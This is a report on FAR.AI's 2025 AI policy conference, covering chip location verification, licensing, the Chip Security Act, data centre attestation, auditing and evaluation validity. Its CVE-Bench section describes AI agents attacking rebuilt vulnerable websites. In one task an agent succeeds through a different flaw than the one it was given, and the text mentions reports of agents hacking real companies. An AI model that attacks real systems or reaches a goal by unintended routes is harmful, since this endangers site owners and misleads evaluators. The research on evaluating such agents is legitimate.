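# FAR.AI's 2025 Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference and its published recap

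## Why the conference was held and who took part

The Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference took place in Washington, D.C., on Saturday May 31 and Sunday June 1, 2025. It covered tools that could make rules for artificial intelligence enforceable, such as chips that can report their location or secure facilities for testing AI models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, organised the conference. On July 9, 2025, it published an account of the event, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* ("the recap"), credited to FAR.AI Staff. Most of the public information about the conference comes from FAR.AI itself, through the recap, its other pages and the recordings it released.

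The conference ran from May 31 to June 1, 2025. Those dates appear in the text of FAR.AI's event page, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025), in its press release of the same title (2025), and in its quarterly newsletter, *Building Bridges* (2025). Other FAR.AI material has the date wrong. In the recap, FAR.AI's staff placed the conference in April, and the event page's header and the labels on several recordings give May 30 as the first day.

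### Organisers, money and audience

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, co-founded the organisation in 2022. Its home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, lists its work as research, workshops, grants, testing models for their developers before release, and advising governments. This work gives FAR.AI an interest in the idea that technical tools can unblock policy, which is relevant when weighing its staff's reports that the tools are nearly ready.

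Three partners helped organise the event: the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy think tank; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank; and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history of work for the US military. FAR.AI called the event nonpartisan.

The money for the conference came from FAR.AI's general funds and two donors, Nevin Freeman and Brandon Goldman. FAR.AI gives only the donors' names. Freeman is probably a co-founder of the digital currency company Reserve, whom CoinDesk's *Nevin Freeman* describes as concerned about the long-term risks of AI. Goldman is probably a partner at the investment firm Lionheart Ventures who says in Foresight Institute's *Brandon Goldman* that he focuses on AI safety. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it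 had won commitments of that size for its general funds during 2025. The main funders were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund, which an association of AI developers supports, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Helen Toner, one of the keynote speakers, works at CSET.

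FAR.AI aimed the event at researchers and engineers, "especially in hardware", and at policymakers who wanted to learn more. A few terms recur in their talks:

- *Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models.
- *Export controls* are rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to certain countries, above all China.
- An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves.
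- *Verification* means establishing that a claim about an AI system or a data centre is true without relying on the word of whoever makes it. A company that tests its own model and publishes the score has done an evaluation, but outsiders still have to take the score on trust.
- *Technical AI governance*, the field that the organisers hoped to strengthen, covers technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI.

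### Gleave's argument

In *Day 1 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) began by saying that people tend to argue about AI policy as a spectrum from innovation, meaning rapid progress, to safety, meaning onerous and expensive regulation. He thought this framing described the present fairly well, because the technical mechanisms that good policy needs do not yet exist. A government that cannot measure or check anything has to choose between a blunt rule and no rule, and each side of the debate dislikes the other's choice. If engineers build the missing mechanisms, policymakers get new options, some of which may add a good deal of safety while slowing progress only a little.

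He named two gaps that he considered ready for this approach. Outsiders have no secure way to test the most capable models for dangerous weapons knowledge, and export controls "run on paperwork and trust" even though chips could report their own location. Filling these gaps requires policymakers, who can tell researchers which problems are real, and researchers in universities, nonprofits and companies, who can develop and deploy solutions. FAR.AI held the conference in Washington to bring the two groups together.

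Missing tools are only one source of the deadlock. People also disagree about how large the risks are and who should bear the burden of reducing them, and better tools do not settle those disagreements. Gleave acknowledged that not every problem has a clean technical solution. He was optimistic because he believed technology had removed a hard choice in two earlier cases, air pollution and census privacy, though both are more complicated than he suggested.

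### The emissions precedent

According to Gleave, regulators dealing with acid rain had to choose between something like a ban on coal plants, which would have done heavy economic damage, and doing nothing. He says standard techniques for measuring emissions then "changed everything". Hundreds of American power plants now have instruments that record their emissions in real time. Each plant has a cap, and its operator can idle the plant, fit filters or buy permits from another utility.

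*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) supports his claim about cost. Congress created the programme in 1990 to cut yearly emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The government gave power plants allowances, each good for one ton, and from 2000 it limited the total to 8.95 million tons a year across about 3,200 generating units. Plants owed a fine of $2,000 for each ton they emitted beyond their allowances, and compliance was nearly 100 percent. Emissions from power plants fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, although coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. The programme cost at least 15 percent less than conventional regulation would have, and perhaps as much as 90 percent less.

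But the monitors did this as part of a legal system that also capped pollution. They showed which plants owed the fine. Without the cap, an operator would have had an accurate record of its pollution and little reason to reduce it. In *Building Flexibility with Accountability into Clean Air Programs*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attributes the programme's success to the combination of continuous monitoring, a system for tracking allowances, expensive penalties, and a duty to make up for any excess the following year. According to a 2005 article in the economics magazine Choices, environmental advocates insisted on the monitors in 1990, and the monitors helped build confidence in the market at a significant cost.

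Luck also played a part. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the deregulation of American railways, which made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to eastern power plants. The trading scheme did not last. In 2008 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have tightened the cap, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. Later rules restricted trading between states, and by the 2012 auction an allowance cost 56 cents. Even so, the EPA still required continuous monitoring in 2025, according to a filing reproduced on omb.report.

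The precedent therefore fits the gap Gleave described in chips better than the one in outside testing of models. Export controls already set the legal limit for chips, and a location check would serve as the monitor. For outside testing, he named no rule that would require developers to allow it.

### The privacy precedent

Gleave's other example was differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group without exposing the people in it. An agency that follows it adds "noise", which the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of Population and Housing Disclosure Avoidance* defines as small, random changes to the data. Gleave said differential privacy had solved the seemingly intractable policy problem of making data useful to the public while protecting individuals.

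The definition shows what the method does and where it stops. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the published result is almost equally likely whether or not the person is in the data, so it reveals almost nothing about them. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ also makes the result less accurate. In the textbook method for publishing a headcount, the random error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, which is about 1.4 people when $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 14 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An error of 14 is negligible for a county of 100,000 people but makes the count for a city block of 40 nearly useless.

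So there is still a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The mathematics makes the level of protection measurable and adjustable, which is a real gain over methods whose protection nobody can quantify. But somebody still has to choose the level, and people who want precise local data will choose a different one from people who fear exposure. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that when the Census Bureau used the method for the 2020 census, experts worried that it could distort the data. The bureau made adjustments.

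The dispute extended to the method itself a year after Gleave's speech, when the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in all the bureau's data products. The ban was issued on June 4, 2026, and took effect immediately, without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). It applies only to new products and does not affect the published 2020 census, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The ban followed a political campaign. Columbia Gorge News quotes a fellow at the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, who wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction".

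The remaining options are to publish coarser figures, for counties instead of neighbourhoods, or to withhold some figures. Older techniques, such as swapping records between households, protect privacy less well. Mather (2026), in *Big news on disclosure avoidance*, cites the bureau's own finding that they were not designed to resist modern attempts to reconstruct a database and identify the people in it. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), expects less privacy, less usable data, or both. This is close to the dilemma Gleave had described as solved. The method depended on officials being willing to use it, and they changed their minds even though nobody had refuted the mathematics.

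### Heim on what technologists contribute

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, opened the second day with a case for involving technical people that does not depend on any enforcement tool. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim (2025) divided their contribution into three parts, the first of which is finding out what is going on. His career in the field began when he plotted the compute that developers used to train AI systems and saw it doubling every six months, which multiplies it about a thousandfold in five years. He also pointed to estimates of the energy that large data centres will need, the research group Epoch AI's tracking of models' test scores, and a database of more than 700 supercomputers that he and colleagues had published. Officials can learn from this work that there is something to decide, although it does not judge whether the trends are good.

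Analysis that bears on a particular decision comes next. Heim's examples mostly compared the United States and China. They covered the number and quality of AI chips each country produces, and what it would mean if China could connect new power supplies to its grid more easily.

His third part was building the mechanisms themselves, and his main request of the engineers was for more work on verification. At the time, he said, the public simply trusted AI companies about what they were doing. That might be acceptable for now but not in the long run, and agreements between countries would also need checks, as arms control did in the Cold War. "Trusting the math is sometimes better than trusting the people," he said, but he added that whether an AI system is good is not a technical property. A test score can inform that judgment but can't replace it.

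Heim used DeepSeek as an example of what happens when such people are scarce. The Chinese company had released a strong model and reported training it with only about 2,000 GPU chips. People in Washington compared that with talk of 100,000 GPUs at OpenAI and concluded that compute no longer mattered, that China had won, and that export controls were pointless. Heim considered the release fairly predictable and the conclusion wrong. The comparison is a poor one because the 2,000 chips were for one training run, while the 100,000 figure describes a company's whole stock. On stage, Heim referred listeners to his article rather than arguing the point at length, and he admitted that someone who works on compute might be biased about its importance. The episode still supports his more modest claim that few people in the policy debate understood what DeepSeek's number meant.

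### Who came, and what they could repeat

FAR.AI put attendance at more than 150 in its press release, newsletter and recap. Heim guessed "200, 300" from looking round the room. FAR.AI's figure is better because the organiser had the registrations, though "more than" means the actual number could be higher. In *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026* (2026), FAR.AI reported over 200 participants at the second conference, held in March 2026.

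The names of ordinary attendees are private, but the event page and its list of recordings together identify 34 speakers. About 20 came from think tanks, advocacy groups and other nonprofits, including Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. The next largest group came from universities and included Sarah Cen of Stanford and Ben Bucknall of Oxford. Two speakers held elected office: Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Alex Bores of the New York State Assembly. Few speakers came from industry. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was the only one from a leading AI developer, and Irene Solaiman came from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. No speaker came from a company that designs the leading AI chips, such as Nvidia, although many of the proposals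 would require such companies to change their products. Engineers from those companies may have been in the audience. Heim was delighted to see hardware engineers in Washington at all, and his highlight of the first day was watching people bring in GPUs and demonstrate things on them.

The conference ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. For journalists, everything was off the record by default, but speakers in the main hall could choose to go on the record, and conversations in a separate press room were on the record unless a participant asked otherwise. FAR.AI wanted candid discussion but also wanted to publish some of the talks.

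FAR.AI has posted 27 recordings of talks but none of the hardware demonstrations. Seven of the 24 speakers listed on the event page do not appear in the recordings, including Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, Samuel Hammond of FAI, which co-organised the event, and Saif Khan, a keynote speaker who was then advising the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. FAR.AI gives no reason for these omissions.

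## Proposals for tracking chips and verifying how they are used

Gleave had said that export controls depend on paperwork and trust, which smugglers exploit. The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but companies in many other countries can import them legally. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the importer disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000 bound for a single data centre.

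Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise and colleagues call the diversion indisputable but say its exact volume is unknown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

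Representative Bill Foster told the conference a story about the limits of inspections in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025). He said that Nvidia inspected a new data centre in Singapore and found everything in order, but that when the inspectors came back a week or two later, the building was empty. He did not name the data centre.

### How a chip can prove where it is

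Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, wants every advanced chip to be able to prove its location. The method relies on a *hardware root of trust*, a protected component holding a secret key with which the chip proves its identity. Foster said that all the high-end GPUs already have one. The check takes four steps:

1. Someone puts a trusted device at a known place in the data centre and connects it to the network there.
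2. The device sends a GPU a challenge, which is a number the chip cannot have seen before.
3. The GPU signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The device checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and the time the reply took, which limits how far away the chip can be.

No signal travels faster than light, and this one has to go there and back. If the reply takes a time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ is therefore at most half of what light covers in that time. For 10 microseconds,

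$$d \le \frac{ct}{2} = \frac{(3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{m/s}) \times (10 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{s})}{2} = 1{,}500\ \text{m},$$

or a little under a mile. The chip is probably nearer still. Light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which brings the limit down to about 1 km, and the chip spends part of the 10 microseconds signing. A careful inspector would assume 1.5 km anyway, because a cheat might use a faster link.

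A slow network makes a chip look further away than it is, so a slow or missing reply proves little by itself. Nothing can make a distant chip reply early, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, unless a smuggler has extracted its secret key and left a small device behind to reply in its place.

Foster thought an iPhone could serve as the trusted device if its owner could not alter its software. Satellites would locate the phone, and the phone would check the GPUs one at a time. At 10 microseconds per GPU, checking a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would take about a second. The phone's own position is the weak point. Transformer notes that GPS signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. If thieves moved the phone with the chips and faked its position, every chip would pass the check.

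Grunewald describes a version that needs no device in the building, in which "landmark" servers at known places send the challenge over longer distances. This is less precise, because each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the distance the inspector cannot rule out. CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to find a missing chip but usually enough to tell which country the chip is in, and export controls depend on the country.

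### Licences that expire

Foster acknowledged that a location check would not stop anyone from stealing the chips. To address this, he proposed a *time-limited licence*, which would have to be valid for a chip to start up. The owner would renew it, perhaps every six months, with a body controlled by trusted democracies. At each start, the chip would check the licence's expiry date against a protected timer in the GPU module. The chip would not need a constant internet connection.

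This works only with *secure boot*, which means the chip accepts only startup software that its manufacturer has approved. Otherwise the owner could install software that skips the licence check, or go back to an old version with a known flaw. Foster found Nvidia's public manuals unclear about whether a debug mode bypasses secure boot. He said exported chips could not have such a mode, and that he had not fully resolved the issue in his own mind.

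Foster also did not want an American president to decide alone who gets a licence. The equipment and materials for making advanced chips come from six or eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and he proposed splitting the licensing key among them. If six countries shared the key, any four could issue a licence.

Foster did not specify a scheme, but the standard one, Shamir's secret sharing, shows how this is possible. It hides the key $s$ in a cubic curve with random coefficients,

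$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3,$$

and gives each country one point on the curve. Four points determine a cubic, so four countries can recover $s$ by calculating $f(0)$. Three points fit every possible value of $s$ equally well, so three countries learn nothing.

The system would still work if it lost any two members, which mattered to Foster because a war might end Taiwan's government. Congress would have to accept that the United States had no veto, since four other countries could license chips over its objection. Foster saw this as part of the appeal, because he hoped that international AI safety conferences would start to "mean something" once governments were negotiating the conditions for running GPUs. Renewals would also give regulators leverage over owners who don't smuggle chips. If Elon Musk stopped reporting what he did with his chips, Foster said, officials could raise it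 when his licence came up for renewal.

### The Chip Security Act

Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, two weeks before the conference. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version. Foster said he and Cotton agreed on "approximately nothing". Foster had earlier told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting. The bill he described at the conference would require the location checks but only order a study of licences.

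The mandate then became looser. The 2025 bill gave the industry 180 days after enactment. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a new version that allows a year and counts "periodic on-site audits" as a chip security mechanism, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among the options, so it could comply without timing any replies. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that owners who know when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. If Foster's Singapore story is accurate, even a surprise visit offers assurance only for that day.

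Foster returned to the subject at FAR.AI's second conference, days after the vote. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (FAR.AI staff, 2026) reports in its summary of his keynote that the committee had passed the act "near-unanimously" and that cryptographic location verification makes it workable. The summary does not mention that the committee's text left this verification optional.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that legislators moved in July 2026 to add the act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing denounced the plan. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding a measure to it is a good way to pass one that might stall by itself. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on December 3, according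 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that no other lawmaker's approval was still needed. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text. Faisal writes that the act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the choice between them was still open.

Foster plans to introduce a separate, stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

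### Feasibility, cost and foreign buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Foster, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster is the only source for the quotation, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked.

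Nvidia's later conduct supports him. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to verify their chips' locations with its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, as many as Foster imagined in one data centre. The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

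It is less clear whether such a check would withstand determined smugglers. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET expect it to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but they also find "significant shortcomings" that they think the debate has neglected. They recommend timed replies backed by physical inspections, with a certified third party running the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's own service, so Nvidia would be checking buyers while profiting from the sales.

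Most of the low cost estimates come from IAPS, which favours the idea. Transformer reports that IAPS puts the software update at less than $1 million and each landmark server at about $25,000 a year. With 100 to 500 servers, that comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These sums are tiny compared with the $1 billion of chips smuggled in three months, but they leave out the inspectors who would have to follow up failed checks. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

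Nvidia has worried mainly about trust. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned the company about "serious security issues" and said American experts had revealed that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both would be bad ideas. Critics of the act add that foreign buyers may turn to suppliers such as China's Huawei, although Huawei's chips are well behind.

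Supporters answer, correctly, that checking a chip's location by timing its signed reply requires neither a kill switch nor access to the customer's data. But time-limited licences let the licensing body disable a chip by withholding a renewal. Foster wants both measures, so foreign buyers who see the act as a step towards remote control understand his plans correctly.

Some buyers may accept tracking if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin about new paperwork for honest customers, but said his firm would "by all means" adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped to win approval. This is only one firm, but other buyers would probably reason the same way if they couldn't get Nvidia chips otherwise.

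### Remote use

A company in China can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, so Foster's location check would not show who is using a chip. A commentary in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Martin quotes the department as saying that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. The rule requires companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy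 response to a scandal over Huang, whom news reports had linked to a technology executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China. Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide and asked Congress to write it into law.

The rule closes a legal gap but again depends on paperwork and trust, because an official considering a licence has to believe what a data centre's operator says about its customers and their work.

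### Checking what a data centre runs

Onni Aarne of IAPS proposed a way for operators to back up such statements. His talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025), started from two existing technologies. *Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about what it is and what software it runs. *Confidential computing* runs code in a sealed part of a processor, so outsiders can check which code is running without seeing the data. Aarne wanted to extend both from single devices to a whole data centre, and to add access controls and tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could consult.

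An operator could then prove particular facts and keep the rest secret. It could show a regulator that it was continuously meeting security requirements, or show a foreign government that a model was running with agreed safeguards. It could also prove a model's general architecture without revealing its weights, the commercially valuable numbers that training produces. Aarne said much of the technology exists in a patchwork without common standards, and that governments cannot mandate or negotiate over something nobody has precisely specified. The protocols for combining the pieces also still needed research.

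Tina Morrison had encountered the same problem as a regulator of health technology during her 17 years with the federal government. Companies submitted test reports as PDFs, she said, and some pasted in screenshots, which are nearly impossible to verify. She had since joined EQTYLab, a startup whose software produces signed records of computations. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025), she explained that a record covers the data, the code, where the work ran and who ran it. The software condenses each step into a short digital fingerprint and links the fingerprints together, so that a later change to any step would show.

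Morrison's example was MindEye 2, an AI model for medical imaging. EQTYLab verified its test results without rerunning the work or showing an auditor the model or the data. Morrison put the extra computing at 10 percent. That figure comes from the firm that sells the product, and her talk gave no measurements to support it. If it holds at scale, signed records would add about $10 million to a $100 million training run. A signed record proves only that a test took place as described, not that the test was a good one.

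### Checking a rival

Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance at Oxford, distinguished between checking a system you control and checking one that somebody else controls. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025), he compared checking your own system to interrogating it about what it was doing last night. Computer scientists have long worked on this kind of verification, which is close to asking whether they built the system correctly. When somebody else runs the system, the verifier faces the same technical difficulties and must also rely on signals from a party that may want to mislead.

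Trager thought this harder kind was essential because developers balance safety against performance, and competition can lead them to turn an advance in safety into extra performance. Suppose that rival developers each test a model for six months before release, and a new method gives the same assurance in three. They could keep testing for six months and release safer models. But each fears that the others will release early, so all of them may test for only three months and end up faster but no safer. If each could verify that the others were testing for longer, they might agree to spend some of the saved time on making their models safer. They would still have to want the agreement, just as power companies needed a cap on emissions as well as monitors.

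Verification between rival countries is also difficult because somebody has to make the root of trust, and a Chinese inspector has little reason to believe a certificate signed by an American company's chip. Physical inspection avoids relying on the chip, but counting processors doesn't show what they compute.

At the 2026 conference, Dominic Rizzo of zeroRISC presented roots of trust with open-source designs, which anyone can examine. FAR.AI's staff report that Chromebooks and data centres already use this technology, which comes from the OpenTitan project. Rizzo, whose company works on such components, suggested protecting chip makers from some legal liability if they follow standard security practices, rather than relying on penalties. Open designs reduce but do not remove the need to trust the manufacturer, because a buyer still has to verify that the physical chip matches the published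 design.

Even a much simpler claim, that a company is serving a particular version of an AI model, was hard to verify in 2026. Ben Bucknall of Oxford told the same conference that people who use a model over the internet cannot reliably tell which version they are getting, or whether it has changed since the day before. A company may switch between versions, or serve a compressed one at busy times, without telling anyone. The remedies Bucknall listed include attestation by trusted hardware and disclosure by the company. Until outsiders can check the version, they cannot be sure that the public is using the model that an evaluator tested.

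## Proposals on testing, auditing and safety plans

Even if outsiders could confirm which version of a model a company is serving, they would still need to find out what that version can do. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, called the lack of such knowledge outside the AI companies an "information deficit". He thought it affected more than regulators. A government department buying an AI system needs to know what the system can do, and a legislature that decides against regulation should know what it is leaving unregulated.

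### What developers disclose

Bucknall measured the deficit with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford score AI developers on how much they publish. The average score was 89 percent for information about a model's capabilities, 47 percent for its risks, 31 percent for mitigations (steps to reduce those risks) and 15 percent for its impacts. The index measures only disclosure, so a company can score well by openly describing a dangerous model. Bucknall thought the score for impacts might be low partly because developers have no good way to measure how their systems affect society. If so, a law requiring them to publish more would achieve little until somebody worked out how to collect the information.

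He and his co-authors had sorted the open technical problems into a grid. One side lists what policymakers might want to govern: data, compute, models and deployment. The other lists what they need to be able to do about each, such as assess it, verify claims about it, or turn a policy aim into a technical specification. To assess models, for instance, researchers have to keep test questions out of the training data, because a model that has seen the answers will score too well. To verify claims about data, they need a way to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset.

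Much of the missing information has to come from evaluations. Bucknall wanted them to be valid, meaning they measure what the evaluator thinks they measure. They also have to be affordable, and others should be able to replicate the results, which is hard when a different model version or hardware can change a score. An outside evaluator also needs expertise and enough access to the model to run the test.

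### What people mean by an audit

Miranda Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology. When she started it, one of the first questions people asked her was what an audit is, even though they all knew they wanted one. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) warned that vague terms can produce laws that look rigorous but miss the real risks.

Her team looked at what she guessed were hundreds of assessment efforts and found that they vary in scope. At the broad end, testers are free to look for problems nobody foresaw. Other assessments work through a list of harms, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, or examine a single risk in depth. At the narrow end, an assessor checks one precise claim, such as whether a score exceeds a limit. Assessors also vary in independence. They may be the developer's own staff, outsiders under contract,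 or groups that have no relationship with the company and may be hostile to it.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, using a specific measure of bias. Officials can compare the results across companies, but an auditor who calculates one number is unlikely to discover a new form of discrimination. By contrast, some companies use red teaming, in which their own staff try to make a model misbehave before its release. These testers can find unexpected problems early enough to fix them, but the public has to trust the company's account of what they found.

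A completely independent auditor may not get the technical details needed to check a company's claims. Bogen therefore advised policymakers to start from a goal, choose the kind of assessment that suits it, and define what would count as an inadequate effort. She also advised them to decide the consequences of a bad result beforehand, because she had seen companies dismiss problems that audits and evaluations had identified.

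### Secret questions and secret models

In the opening speech, Gleave discussed why outsiders often could not test whether a model would help somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Much of the relevant expertise is classified and held in national laboratories. Specialists told Gleave that they often could not test the leading models because they would have to send their questions over the public internet. Developers, meanwhile, want to keep their models' weights from leaking.

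He proposed a secure testing environment run by a trusted third party. The developer would load its model there, the laboratory would load its questions, and neither would see the other's material. Gleave considered this "very solvable", since several cloud providers already hold the relevant certifications. Confidential computing could reduce how much either side has to trust the operator. This setup would also keep the questions out of future training data, which was one of the problems in Bucknall's grid.

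The institutional questions look harder. The result of such a test may be classified, so someone has to decide who may see it and whether the developer must delay a release because of it. The general technique was also still a research topic a year later. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers for the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They discussed how third parties could get trustworthy evidence about a model without unrestricted access to its weights.

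Developers let some outside evaluators test models before release. The nonprofit METR has done this for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research has done it for OpenAI.

These evaluators are moderately independent on Bogen's scale, since they rely on the company for access. To help outsiders trust such an arrangement, she suggested limiting a company's control over what evaluators share and when. A warning that arrives after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it. Testing by invitation also doesn't solve the problem Gleave raised, because a national laboratory still needs a place secure enough to ask its classified questions.

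### What a score measures

Anka Reuel of Stanford argued at FAR.AI's 2026 conference that access is of little use if the test is poor. Her example was OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of medical test questions. According to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, OpenAI used it to support the claim that GPT-5 could help people make healthcare decisions. But nobody had matched the questions to clinically recognised conditions or shown that a higher score leads to better outcomes for patients, so the test's validity for that claim, in Bucknall's terms, was unproven.

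Reuel also asked how much of a score is noise. Her example was an AI agent that screens people for welfare benefits and has a reported accuracy of 90 percent. Once she accounted for uncertainty, its real accuracy could have been anywhere from 72 to 100 percent. Part of this uncertainty comes from the limited number of test cases. If an agent gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases right, the usual 95 percent range is approximately

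$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 90 percent on 100 cases has an uncertainty range of about 84 to 96 percent. With 400 cases, the range narrows to about 87 to 93 percent. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases, so making a test more reliable soon makes it more expensive. Even a precise score can leave out important differences, because an agent that turns away eligible families and one that approves ineligible ones can both be right 90 percent of the time.

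Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois faced both problems when his group tested whether AI agents can break into websites. Earlier benchmarks had suggested a success rate of about 60 percent, but their tasks were not a representative sample. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws in open-source web applications, taken from a US government database. All were rated critical and published within the same six weeks of 2024. The researchers rebuilt each vulnerable website in an isolated environment and let the agent try eight kinds of attack, such as taking the site offline, stealing files or logging in as the administrator. A program checked whether any attack had worked.

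The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With five attempts each, the best broke into 13 percent of the sites without knowing anything about the flaw, and 25 percent with its published description. In *CVE-Bench*, the conference talk about this work, Kang (2025) gave lower figures of about 10 and 15 percent. Both sets of figures are for old technology. By September 2026, state legislators were responding to reports that AI agents had hacked real companies.

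A success on CVE-Bench doesn't always mean the agent exploited the flaw it was given. In one task, the agent received a description of a flaw in a payroll page, missed it, and got in through an easier flaw in the login form. This counted as a success because the grading program checks only whether an attack worked. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can break into a site with a known flaw, which is useful to the site's owner, but it is less suited to measuring the share of known flaws that AI can exploit. Kang warned that weak scoring is widespread, and that more than half the tasks in some benchmarks for AI agents contain errors.

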